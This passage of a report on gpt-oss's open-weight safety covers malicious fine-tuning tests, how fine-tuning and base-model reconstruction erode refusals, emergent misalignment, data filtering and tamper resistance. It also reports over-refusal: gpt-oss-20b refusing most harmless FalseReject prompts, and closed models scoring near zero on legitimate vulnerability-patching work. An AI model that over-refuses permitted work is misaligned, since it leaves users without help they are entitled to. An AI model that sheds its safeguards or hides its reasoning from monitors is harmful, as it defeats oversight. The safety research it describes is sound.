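The recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed was to provide clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement, and later said that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not tell METR what the thresholds are, how it chose them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how far gpt-oss or o3 was from High, although they can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests.

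METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR's discussion of the High criteria originally mentioned differences between the draft paper and the published one, but METR removed this reference at OpenAI's request. METR says its conclusions did not change. The review is good evidence that OpenAI took criticism of its experiments seriously, but it is not an independent endorsement of the release.

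### How strong is the conclusion?

The cybersecurity finding looks solid for 2025, because the fine-tuned model scored below o3, failed every cyber range scenario unaided and barely improved with training. The biology finding is less certain, because o3 was already close to the High threshold, according to METR, which reports that o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on all but one of four biology tests, ProtocolQA.

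The tested model scored slightly below o3, which is itself slightly below High, so the margin for error is small. The evidence for a safety margin in biology comes largely from the two laboratory troubleshooting tests, where all the models scored below the experts. OpenAI used only o3 as its closed baseline. A comparison with ChatGPT agent would have helped, because OpenAI had released that system less than three weeks earlier and was treating it as High in biology.

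OpenAI probably overestimated the marginal risk of gpt-oss because it did not fine-tune the rival open models. R1 would probably score higher after MFT, which would narrow the lead OpenAI measured for a fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst case, and say they lacked the capacity to train all of them. They also estimated what browsing would add to R1 by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently based on R1.

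Two models with equal scores could still pose different risks, because one may be easier for an attacker to use. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80 GB processor, while R1, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, are much more expensive to run and modify. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of use and the rate of hallucination as factors they did not measure. Hallucination may make gpt-oss less dangerous, since a novice would struggle to spot its many confident mistakes.

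A more basic uncertainty is how benchmark scores relate to real harm. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by what novices could achieve with a model's help, but it compared the model's answers with those of experts and reported no trial of gpt-oss with novices. A novice might fail in the laboratory despite excellent written advice, or succeed with advice that falls short of an expert's. OpenAI describes most of its tests as harmless proxies for important steps, and says its judgement of High also considers threat models and safeguards. This approach is reasonable, but it makes the judgement harder to check.

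MFT may also have missed some of what the model can do. OpenAI's training sets were fairly small and incomplete, and its tools were simple. Additional pretraining might restore some of the dangerous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out, but OpenAI did not test this directly.

OpenAI did look for gains beyond RL. Taking the most common of many answers did not improve the biology scores. In cybersecurity, none of the additional methods, including imitating successful solutions written by a precursor of o3, raised the score by more than four percentage points. Attackers in 2025 would probably have struggled to do much better.

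The downloadable weights have not changed, but later attackers have better tools. Some developers now sell fine-tuning as a service. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the American start-up Thinking Machines offers its own open model for customisation through a product called Tinker. Such services can spare customers much of the infrastructure that OpenAI's imagined attacker had to supply, although the company running the service can also notice abuse.

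By late 2026, an attacker would probably start from a stronger model anyway. On software work tasks that Amazon kept out of training, its open-weight Ergo scored 65.4% and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 55.3%, though this is only indirect evidence about biology or hacking. More generally, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind leading closed ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, so o3 no longer indicates what the best models can do.

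The additional risk from gpt-oss itself has therefore probably shrunk since its release. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could each add little and still reach High together, which is why they also consider absolute risk.

### Have other developers adopted the method?

At least one other developer has run a similar study. Thinking Machines released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026 and, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), intends others to fine-tune it. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, external tests by four organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. Documentation for Inkling hosted by NVIDIA also mentions tests of versions with suppressed refusals.

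Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. But it described a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities as "important but not sufficient", and it also asked whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation and ability to handle images and sound could make harmful capabilities easier to use. That question covers part of what OpenAI's comparison of scores left out.

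Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also support this kind of testing. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, they cite OpenAI's study and call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They would test a wider range of modifications than OpenAI did, including merging models and editing their weights directly. They also point out that a well-resourced team can publish its modified version, so ordinary users need no technical skill to benefit from the work.

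Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a cautious release. Selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI then widened access and released the weights last. Tse and colleagues mention safety evaluations but do not specify whether Z.AI fine-tuned the model as an attacker would.

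## What happens to the post-training when users fine-tune the models?

OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning to test how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. Most developers who fine-tune the models presumably have ordinary goals, such as building an assistant that reasons in their customers' language or knows their industry. Even harmless fine-tuning can disrupt what the models learned in post-training about when to refuse, how to reason and how to format answers.

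### OpenAI's own example

OpenAI expected developers to train the models further. Its *Cookbook*, a collection of programming guides, includes one on fine-tuning gpt-oss with Hugging Face's software, dated 5 August 2025, the day of the models' release.

The guide trains the model on a dataset called Multilingual-Thinking so that it learns to write its chain of thought (CoT) in languages other than English. *Tutorial how to fine-tune gpt-oss*, by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, uses the same dataset. According to the tutorial, the examples come from users' questions translated from English into four other languages. Microsoft's *Distributed fine-tuning of OpenAI gpt-oss-20b* also uses this dataset by default.

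A training example in the harmony format might pair a Spanish question with Spanish reasoning on the analysis channel and a Spanish answer on the final channel. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on such examples makes the model more likely to reason and answer in Spanish. The developer changes the language of the reasoning but keeps harmony's markers, roles and channels. Training on questions and answers without this formatting would be riskier, because the model could unlearn the markers that software needs to separate the reasoning from the answer.

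Updating every parameter takes far more memory than running the model, so these tutorials use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 96,000, or about 1% as many. Unsloth also puts the share of parameters trained at about 1%. The developer can store the trained matrices, called an adapter, separately and remove them to get the original model back.

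### Getting back to 4 bits

The compressed format of gpt-oss complicates fine-tuning. OpenAI released the expert weights in MXFP4, which is too coarse to represent small training updates. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* therefore recommends converting the weights to 16 bits before SFT. At that precision, gpt-oss-20b takes up about 42 GB and no longer fits on the 16 GB machines OpenAI designed it for.

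Rounding the weights back to 4 bits saves the memory but can undo some of the fine-tuning. Suppose a weight starts at 1.5 times its block's scaling factor, and the neighbouring values the format allows are 1 and 2. If fine-tuning moves the weight to 1.6, rounding returns it to 1.5, and it has to pass 1.75 before it rounds to 2. Because every expert weight starts exactly on an allowed value, rounding can erase many small changes.

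Quantization-aware training avoids this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes can add up until they alter the rounded values. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025), a post by engineers from NVIDIA and the SGLang project, measured the effect on reasoning in other languages and on answering harmless prompts from FalseReject, the over-refusal test.

| gpt-oss-20b | Multilingual reasoning passed | FalseReject passed |
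|---|---|---|
| Original, 4 bits | 16% | 30% |
| After SFT, 16 bits | 99% | 98% |
| After SFT, then simple rounding to 4 bits | 89% | 59% |
| After SFT, then quantization-aware training | 100% | 97% |

Simple rounding erased 10 of the 83 points gained in multilingual reasoning, but 39 of the 68 gained on FalseReject. A developer who tested only the 16-bit version would have released a model that refused much more often than expected. The second round of training recovered nearly all of the loss. NVIDIA got worse results when it skipped the 16-bit stage and went straight to quantization-aware training.

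A developer can also keep the 4-bit weights unchanged and run the adapter alongside them in higher precision. This avoids the rounding problem, but the software then has to handle both the weights and the adapter.

The 30% score also provides missing evidence on over-refusal. If a pass means that the model answered, the original gpt-oss-20b refused about 70% of these harmless prompts. No closed model in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* refused as many as half on the same benchmark. The comparison is rough, since LMSYS used a subset and did not explain its grading, but it suggests that gpt-oss-20b is unusually strict on prompts that merely sound dangerous. In LMSYS's example, the original model refused to list five ways to make fire, while the fine-tuned one answered, starting with matches and lighters.

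### Greek reasoning, and some misplaced answers

The most detailed study of harmless fine-tuning on gpt-oss is *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), from a Greek company. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b and three other models on about 118,000 examples, mostly in Greek, half with a chain of thought and half with only an answer. They then tested the models on 5,156 Greek problems in maths, common sense and logic, asking them to end each response with an answer line in a set format.

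After the first round of training, gpt-oss-20b often left out that line, so the team gave it extra training on format before release.

| Percentage of responses | Original | After fine-tuning | After format repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in Greek | 0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Answer line missing, maths | 2.4 | 34.9 | 17.2 |
| Answer line missing, common sense | 5.2 | 83.5 | 25.7 |
| Answer line missing, logic | 0.7 | 77.4 | 50.9 |
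| Correct, maths | 90.7 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Correct, common sense | 63.2 | 53.7 | 53.3 |

The original model never reasoned in Greek, even about Greek questions. After fine-tuning, it almost always reasoned in Greek about Greek questions, as the team wanted, and still reasoned in English about English ones. Its Greek grammar also improved, with 40 of 58 test responses judged correct, up from 32 of 57.

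The drop in maths is mostly a failure to follow the requested format rather than a loss of ability. When the repaired model included the answer line, it got 94.4% of the maths problems right. Those problems may have been easier than average, so the model may still have lost some ability. On separate tests that required no written reasoning, the repaired model scored 3.2 points lower in Greek than the original model.

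The released model also confused harmony's channels, putting the answer in the reasoning in 10.3% of its responses. The original model did so in 0.5%, though the team measured that rate on English questions. Because the reasoning is usually hidden in ordinary use, a user could get an incomplete reply even though the model had found the answer.

Faulty software can produce the same symptoms. In the grammar test, the program that split the responses left a stray channel marker in front of gpt-oss's answers, so the grading model marked correct answers as wrong. Fine-tuning appeared to have damaged gpt-oss's grammar until Kirouane and Petrocheilos fixed the program.

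Fine-tuning results can also vary a lot by chance. Three training runs of a Qwen model used identical data and settings except for the random seed. Average accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 76.4%, and the share of missing answer lines from 3% to 41%. The language of the model's reasoning didn't change. A developer who fine-tunes gpt-oss once and sees accuracy fall by five points therefore can't be sure that the training data caused the drop. The rise in missing answer lines on common sense, from 5.2% to 83.5%, is much harder to attribute to chance.

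Reinforcement learning (RL) may repair the model better than more examples would. On the Qwen model, RL with automatically checked answers cut missing answer lines from 24% to 2.5% and leaks from 3.5% to zero. The model still reasoned in Greek afterward. The team did not release an RL-trained version of gpt-oss, so it is unclear whether RL would work as well on that model.

Reasoning in Greek also lengthened gpt-oss-20b's median CoT from 396 tokens to 640, largely because its tokenizer needs more than twice as many tokens for a Greek word as for an English one. This makes the model more expensive to run, but that may be worthwhile for someone who needs to read and check the reasoning.

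### Can fine-tuning stop the model from reasoning?

Many companies have plenty of questions and answers but no record of the reasoning that led to the answers. A reasoning model trained on this data may learn to answer without reasoning first. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, a study of two open models other than gpt-oss, shows that the outcome depends on how the developer represents the missing reasoning.

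*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-R1-8B on chemistry questions. When the training examples left out the reasoning tags, the model stopped producing valid reasoning. When they included an empty pair of tags, it still reasoned on 71% of chemistry questions. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, reasoned on only 60% of maths problems from another test after training with empty tags. Its overall accuracy was 80%, but it got 98% right when it reasoned, which implies only about 53% when it did not.

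gpt-oss may hold on to its reasoning more firmly, at least when the training data includes some. The model page for the Greek version, Kiefer SA's *Sophea OSS v1*, reports that the original gpt-oss-20b opened its analysis channel every time, even with the reasoning effort set to "none". The fine-tuned model did the same, although half of its training examples had no reasoning. Nobody should assume that this would survive training on answers alone.

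Developers sometimes want the model to skip its reasoning. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) used gpt-oss to predict people's choices. Before fine-tuning, the researchers let the model reason freely. During fine-tuning, they supplied the header of the final channel and trained the model only on the answer that followed. This improved its predictions. They also worried that training on the model's own reasoning might teach it socially biased explanations that happened to lead to correct answers. Skipping the reasoning seems a sensible use of the harmony format for a narrow prediction task, but it leaves no chain of thought to monitor.

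### What happens to refusals?

Research on other models suggests that fine-tuning could weaken gpt-oss's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) explains that fine-tuning on harmless data typically makes a model comply with many more harmful requests, sometimes after only about 100 examples. The developer may not notice, because the model can improve at its intended task at the same time.

gpt-oss does not always follow this pattern. EdgeRunner AI, the company behind the military refusal tests, had fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b for military work. In those tests, FitzGerald and colleagues found that the resulting model, EdgeRunner 20B, refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions. The original refused 97.0%. On the questions that gpt-oss-120b had written, both refused 95.3%. Training for the subject had barely affected the refusals, even though the company wanted fewer of them.

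Training that targets refusals has a large effect. The safety examples that Ri and colleagues used made gpt-oss-20b refuse far fewer requests, both harmless and harmful. This gives developers reason to be cautious about the FalseReject result. LMSYS and NVIDIA reported that their model answered almost all the harmless prompts, but they published no test on harmful ones, so the result doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

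*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that training a model on harmless prompts it initially refuses can weaken its refusals of harmful ones. Developers would naturally collect such prompts to fix over-refusal. However, the study used only one training run per condition and detected refusals by searching for set phrases.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that searching for phrases such as "I can't" undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, because training can change how a model words a refusal. The study instead used a separate language model to grade responses to 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones. Testing both kinds of prompt before and after fine-tuning would be a good minimum for anyone changing gpt-oss.

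More alarmingly, narrow training could make a model malicious in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They first saw it in GPT-4o, which expressed hostile views on unrelated subjects after being trained on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the effect in 12 open models, including gpt-oss. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the copies completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about being betrayed by a friend.

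Only two models, Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, became consistently more misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run, and the gpt-oss models did not show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, so gpt-oss-120b may have been unaffected because of its smaller size and not because of OpenAI's safety training. The experiment also measured whether models volunteered harmful ideas, not whether they refused harmful requests, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss could pass this test and still have lost many of its refusals.

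VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) shows that within two weeks of gpt-oss's release, people had published altered copies that would comply with requests OpenAI's version refuses.

### When the customer is an army

EdgeRunner AI wanted fewer refusals because its customers are soldiers, who may need to ask about weapons or terrorist tactics to do their jobs. OpenAI's default policy treats many such questions as dangerous. Military fine-tuning had not reduced refusals, so the company also modified EdgeRunner 20B specifically to reduce them. FitzGerald and colleagues measured the downsides of this modification.

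| Model | Original model | Veterans' questions answered | Change on military tasks | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner 20B | gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Modified version | gpt-oss-20b | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| More heavily modified version | gpt-oss-20b | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | Mistral Small 3.2 | 63.7% | not comparable | not comparable |
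| DeepSeek R1 | unmodified | 66.7% | not comparable | not comparable |

The first modified version refused 29.0% of the veterans' questions and lost little ability on average, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 13.0%. The more heavily modified version did 28% worse on the company's questions about military personnel matters. FitzGerald and colleagues read the failures of such versions and found that the models reasoned at the same length as before but were wrong more often.

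The modification also reduced refusals of non-military prompts. The most lightly modified version refused 95% of them, the version that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions refused 57%, and the version that answered 93.1% refused 10%. FitzGerald and colleagues say that a military model should keep many ordinary safety behaviours, such as those against harassment, and lose only the ones that interfere with a mission. Their results suggest that this is hard to achieve by altering a finished model.

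The unmodified DeepSeek R1 answered almost as many of the veterans' questions as the first modified version, and EdgeRunner Medium, which the company built on a Mistral model, came close too. FitzGerald and colleagues did not report results for the original Mistral model, so it is unclear how much the company's training contributed to EdgeRunner Medium's result. Still, a developer whose work conflicts with OpenAI's policy may do better to choose a different model than to try to remove gpt-oss's refusals.

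FitzGerald and colleagues would prefer to do all the post-training themselves, without the safety data that causes the problem. That would be difficult with gpt-oss because OpenAI did not release the base models.

### Can anyone get the base model back?

Within two weeks of the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, tried to reconstruct the base model of gpt-oss-20b. Morris suspected that most of what the model had learned in pretraining was still in its weights, so a small change might bring back its earlier behaviour. According to VentureBeat, Morris trained about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the total, on ordinary web text.

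The result, gpt-oss-20b-base, continues a passage of text instead of answering as an assistant. It doesn't write a chain of thought by default, and it produces material that OpenAI's version would refuse to write. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried, which shows that at least some memorised pretraining text survived OpenAI's post-training.

Morris's training seems to have changed the model's default behaviour without erasing what OpenAI had taught it. When a prompt looked like a conversation between a human and an assistant, the new model sometimes behaved like a polite chatbot. When Morris used the harmony format, it could still reason through problems, though less well than before. OpenAI's post-training may therefore be less superficial than the small number of parameters Morris trained would suggest.

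This may help explain why EdgeRunner 20B kept its refusals. A model can learn one behaviour for web pages and another for chats, and training in one setting doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour it learned for the other. After its military training, the model presumably still acted as an assistant, the role in which it had learned to refuse. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why harmless fine-tuning erodes refusals in so many other models.

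Morris claims to have recovered the base model's pattern of predictions "with some error", not OpenAI's original weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error without the real base model. Training on web text would make almost any model produce text that resembles web pages, so realistic output is weak evidence that the reconstruction is accurate. Morris's model is useful for studying what gpt-oss-20b memorised, but it can't settle disputes about what OpenAI put in the pretraining data.

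### OpenAI's own fine-tune

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, a content checker that comes in the same two sizes and under the same licence. Developers give it their own written policy and can use it to check users' messages, another model's answers or whole conversations.

The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it with RL on examples of content and policies, rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts. The aim was to teach the model how to apply a policy, so that it could handle policies it had never seen. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total compute for this kind of safety reasoning.

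OpenAI suggests, for example, that a video game forum could use the model to find posts about cheating. Suppose the forum's policy forbids offering or requesting software for cheating in online matches, but allows complaints about cheaters and tips for single-player games. The model should then give these labels.

| Post | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone used an aimbot on me. How do I report them?" | Allowed | It complains about cheating |
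| "Message me for an aimbot that beats the new update" | Violation | It offers cheating software for online play |
| "Here's the infinite-money code for the solo campaign" | Allowed | It concerns a single-player game |

A filter that searched for the word "aimbot" would flag both of the first two posts. A conventional classifier could learn to distinguish them, but someone would first have to label many examples. If the forum later decided to ban single-player cheats too, it would have to relabel some examples and retrain the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the moderators could change one sentence of the policy, and the model would then classify the third post as a violation.

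OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting a response as correct only if every label was right. This is demanding because a model that labelled each policy correctly 90% of the time would get all five labels right only about 59% of the time on a five-policy test, if its errors were independent. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard did better on OpenAI's test than the original gpt-oss models and GPT-5 Thinking, a much more capable general model, so specialised training evidently made up for a large difference in size.

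gpt-oss-safeguard's advantage was smaller on public data. On a moderation dataset OpenAI published in 2022, it scored slightly higher than every other model tested, but its lead over Safety Reasoner was not statistically significant. On ToxicChat, a benchmark built from users' messages to a chatbot, GPT-5 Thinking and Safety Reasoner did slightly better. OpenAI chose the policies and ran all of these tests, so it makes sense for developers with a different kind of policy to test the model on their own examples first.

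OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. The model is more attractive when a platform has few examples or its rules change often.

The other main limit is that having the model write out its reasoning for each item is slow and expensive on a large platform. OpenAI therefore runs a small, fast classifier first and sends only the relevant items to Safety Reasoner. Violations that the classifier misses never reach Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also runs some checks in the background so that users do not have to wait for a verdict.

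gpt-oss-safeguard is not meant to be a chatbot. OpenAI recommends the original gpt-oss models for talking to users, but tested the new models' safety in conversation anyway, because it cannot stop people from using them that way. It did not repeat its tests of what an attacker could achieve. It had added no biology or cybersecurity data during the fine-tuning, and concluded that its earlier worst-case estimates for gpt-oss still applied.

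## How should post-training differ when anyone can change the weights?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show that a developer who publishes weights gives up the ability to withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could not have withdrawn it from the people who were downloading it more than 3 million times a month.

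### The same choices, hosted and released

| Choice | Hosted model | Released weights | What OpenAI did for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The company can adjust them and vary them by customer | Everyone gets the same defaults and can remove them | Trained broad refusals, with safety scores close to o4-mini's |
| Instruction hierarchy | The company controls the highest-ranking message | It protects a host from its users but does not bind whoever runs the model | Trained it, with weaker results than o4-mini's |
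| Visible reasoning | The company can hide or summarise it | Anyone who runs the model can read it | Put no direct pressure on its content and left filtering to deployers |
| Outside filters | Users cannot switch them off | Deployers choose them and can do without | Left them to deployers, then released gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Correction after release | The company can replace the model for everyone | A better version does not remove the old copies | Tested the worst case before release |
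| Hazardous knowledge | Filters and monitoring can block its use | Leaving it out of the weights is the most durable protection | Filtered the pretraining data and reduced some biology datasets |

A hosted model's refusals can depend on who is asking. OpenAI's closed September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, and OpenAI gives selected testers access to the model's most advanced abilities. OpenAI can't check accounts when people run downloaded weights, so gpt-oss has the same defaults for an army medic, a court translator and a teenager.

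The deployer often knows who the users are. A developer of open models could therefore train the model to relax certain refusals when the developer message gives a credible context, such as a court that handles criminal cases. People would lie in that message, but someone who runs the model privately can remove the refusals anyway, so lying gains them little. The danger is greater on a hosting service that lets strangers write developer messages. The host would need a system message that reliably overrides those messages, and OpenAI published no test of conflicts between the two for gpt-oss. Training the model to follow system messages over developer messages more reliably could therefore make looser refusals safer.

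Developers who release a model with visible reasoning should test that reasoning separately from the answer. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, with the closed Claude Opus 4.8. Opus did better, partly because the open models often wrote the secret or forbidden content in their reasoning before refusing in the answer. A benchmark that grades only the answer misses this. Developers should report the results to deployers rather than train the reasoning to look clean, since that could teach the model concealment.

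Outside filters help only a deployer who wants them, but they now take little compute to run. SiliconANGLE describes a classifier with only 3 billion parameters that checks text and images against a policy written in ordinary language, and can tell instructions for making malware from a discussion of cybersecurity. A developer that offers such a filter alongside the weights doesn't have to build every content rule into the model.

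The ability to correct a model after release is the hardest thing to replace when its weights are public. The best substitute is probably a period of hosted access before the weights are published. Mistral, the French AI company, opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights later that month. In between, it kept training the model and let selected partners and state authorities test a version with less moderation. A few weeks of hosted access could expose faults like the ones gpt-oss users found in August 2025, such as invented policies and broken chat templates, while the developer can still fix them for everyone.

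### Do refusals belong in a model that anyone can alter?

Defenders of refusal training point out that most people never change a default. Many will use gpt-oss through a hosting company or an app, and may not know which model they are using. If one of them impulsively asks for help with something harmful and the model refuses, they may not try again. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that a model exposed to more kinds of attack needs a more cautious starting point. Mowshowitz thinks developers who don't provide one are giving up in advance, and that most makers of open models do this.

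Critics reply that refusals have the least effect on the people most worth stopping. OpenAI itself trained gpt-oss's refusals away, and someone who wants to misuse the model can download a copy that another person has altered. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. On this view, the refusals mostly affect honest users who have neither the skill nor the permission to swap models, such as a clerk whose employer installed the standard version.

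Mistral supports the critics' argument with a cybersecurity test in which a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then patch it. Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it. Mistral has a commercial reason to stress this result because it sells a competing model, but scoring near zero on legitimate work is still a serious drawback.

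An example with invented numbers helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, the model refuses 90 of them, and half of the people refused give up, so 45 harmful requests are stopped. If the model also refuses 4% of the 99,900 harmless requests, it makes 3,996 mistakes, or about 89 for each harmful request stopped. If only one refused person in 20 gives up and the rest find an altered copy of the model, there are nearly 900 mistakes for each harmful request stopped.

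So the argument depends largely on what people do after a refusal, and also on the subject. Annoying 89 biology students might be acceptable if one person drops a plan to culture a pathogen, but it isn't worth refusing 89 political jokes to prevent one that somebody might have found offensive.

Hardly anyone has measured how often people whose harmful requests are refused go on to get the same help from an altered model. A hosting company could randomly give users a stricter or looser version of the same model and track what they do after a refusal. If most people with harmful requests stop there, safe defaults are working, but if they soon turn to an altered model, the critics are right. Records of actual harm would also help, especially if investigators noted whether the offender had used an unaltered copy.

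The evidence is indirect. Download counts in the millions for the official gpt-oss files suggest that the defaults reach many people, though a download does not show how anyone uses the model. The critics' clearest case comes from image generation, where Casper and colleagues say that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Determined offenders evidently seek out altered models, but casual chatbot users may not go to the same trouble.

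The evidence favors narrow refusals over broad refusals or none. The case for a refusal is strongest where a single successful misuse could do severe damage and few people have a legitimate need for the answer. It is much weaker for fiction, political argument, or rough language in a document that a user wants translated. In those cases, a deployer can add a filter if the audience needs one, whereas removing a trained refusal takes skill and can damage the model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse broadly, which left most of the work of changing the model's behavior to deployers who wanted less caution.

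### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model is a more durable protection than training it to refuse, which only hides the knowledge. Keeping it out depends mainly on pretraining, and OpenAI tried to do so with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that the company reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their usual weight in the training mix.

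To see whether the reduction had worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. The two perform about equally on general tests such as GPQA and AIME. The researchers gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss and ran both on biology tests. They had expected o4-mini to do better, but it did not, and gpt-oss's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict.

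Wallace and colleagues conclude that reducing the biology data brought no easy safety gain. They also conclude that if removing the text made so little difference, an attacker may gain little by restoring it through further pretraining. The second conclusion is more tentative because nobody tested it, and an attacker would presumably add the most dangerous text available rather than a random half of a biology dataset.

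In the same year, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues had much better results. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about dual-use biology filtered out. The filtered models did far worse on topics related to biological threats and as well as the others on everything else. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over 10,000 training steps, and found substantial resistance throughout.

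Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, compare these results and suggest that how well filtering works may depend on how a developer carries it out. Several differences could explain the gap.

The amount of data removed obviously matters. Suppose a fact appears in five documents. Dropping half of all documents at random has only a 3% chance of removing all five, compared with 77% for a filter that catches 95% of the relevant documents. A large model can learn a good deal from the few mentions that remain. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

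O'Brien's team also compared models that differed only in their data, whereas OpenAI compared two separate products with different training histories. OpenAI says it used large-scale distillation for gpt-oss. If the teacher model contained the filtered biology knowledge, post-training could have restored some of it. OpenAI's experiment also provides little evidence about the weapons filter, because the difference OpenAI reports between the two models is in the biology datasets. Casper and colleagues call the filtering of gpt-oss ineffective, which is a stronger claim than that comparison can support.

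The choice of test also matters, because filtering is good at removing facts, while OpenAI's biology tests also cover skills such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, where general scientific reasoning helps. OpenAI's attack version of gpt-oss could also search the web. O'Brien's team found the same weakness in its own method, since the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering therefore protects best against a person without good sources, who may be the novice in OpenAI's definition of High capability.

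O'Brien's filter was thorough, yet it used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. It also threw out many harmless documents. gpt-oss already knows little outside science and code, so losing more knowledge would be a real drawback.

Filtering training data cannot replace refusals either. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing a whole scientific field gives durable protection, while removing examples of a tendency, such as toxic language, does not. Cybersecurity is even harder to filter, because a model needs much the same knowledge to find a flaw in a program whether it then patches the flaw or exploits it.

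### Making the training hard to undo

Another line of research tries to make post-training itself survive an attack. In the usual design, the developer simulates the attack during training. They copy the model, fine-tune the copy on harmful material, and measure how well it learned. They then adjust the original so that the same attack would work less well, and repeat this many times. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

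L_useful(θ) − λ × L_harmful(A(θ))

Here A(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack. L_useful measures the model's errors on ordinary tasks, and L_harmful measures the attacked copy's errors on harmful ones. The number λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance.

The weakness of tamper-resistant training is that the developer can simulate only some attacks, and a real attacker can choose another learning rate, dataset or method. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues still listed it as an open problem. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". O'Brien's filtered models resisted tampering more than ten times as long as models with existing post-training defences, so filtering is currently the better-supported option.

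A defence has to withstand the most capable attacker who is willing to share the result. Raising the price of an attack from $100 to $10,000 would stop most hobbyists from doing it themselves. It would not stop a funded team, and if that team publishes its modified model, the hobbyists can download it. The defence works better against someone who wants to keep a dangerous model private, since that person has to pay the full cost.

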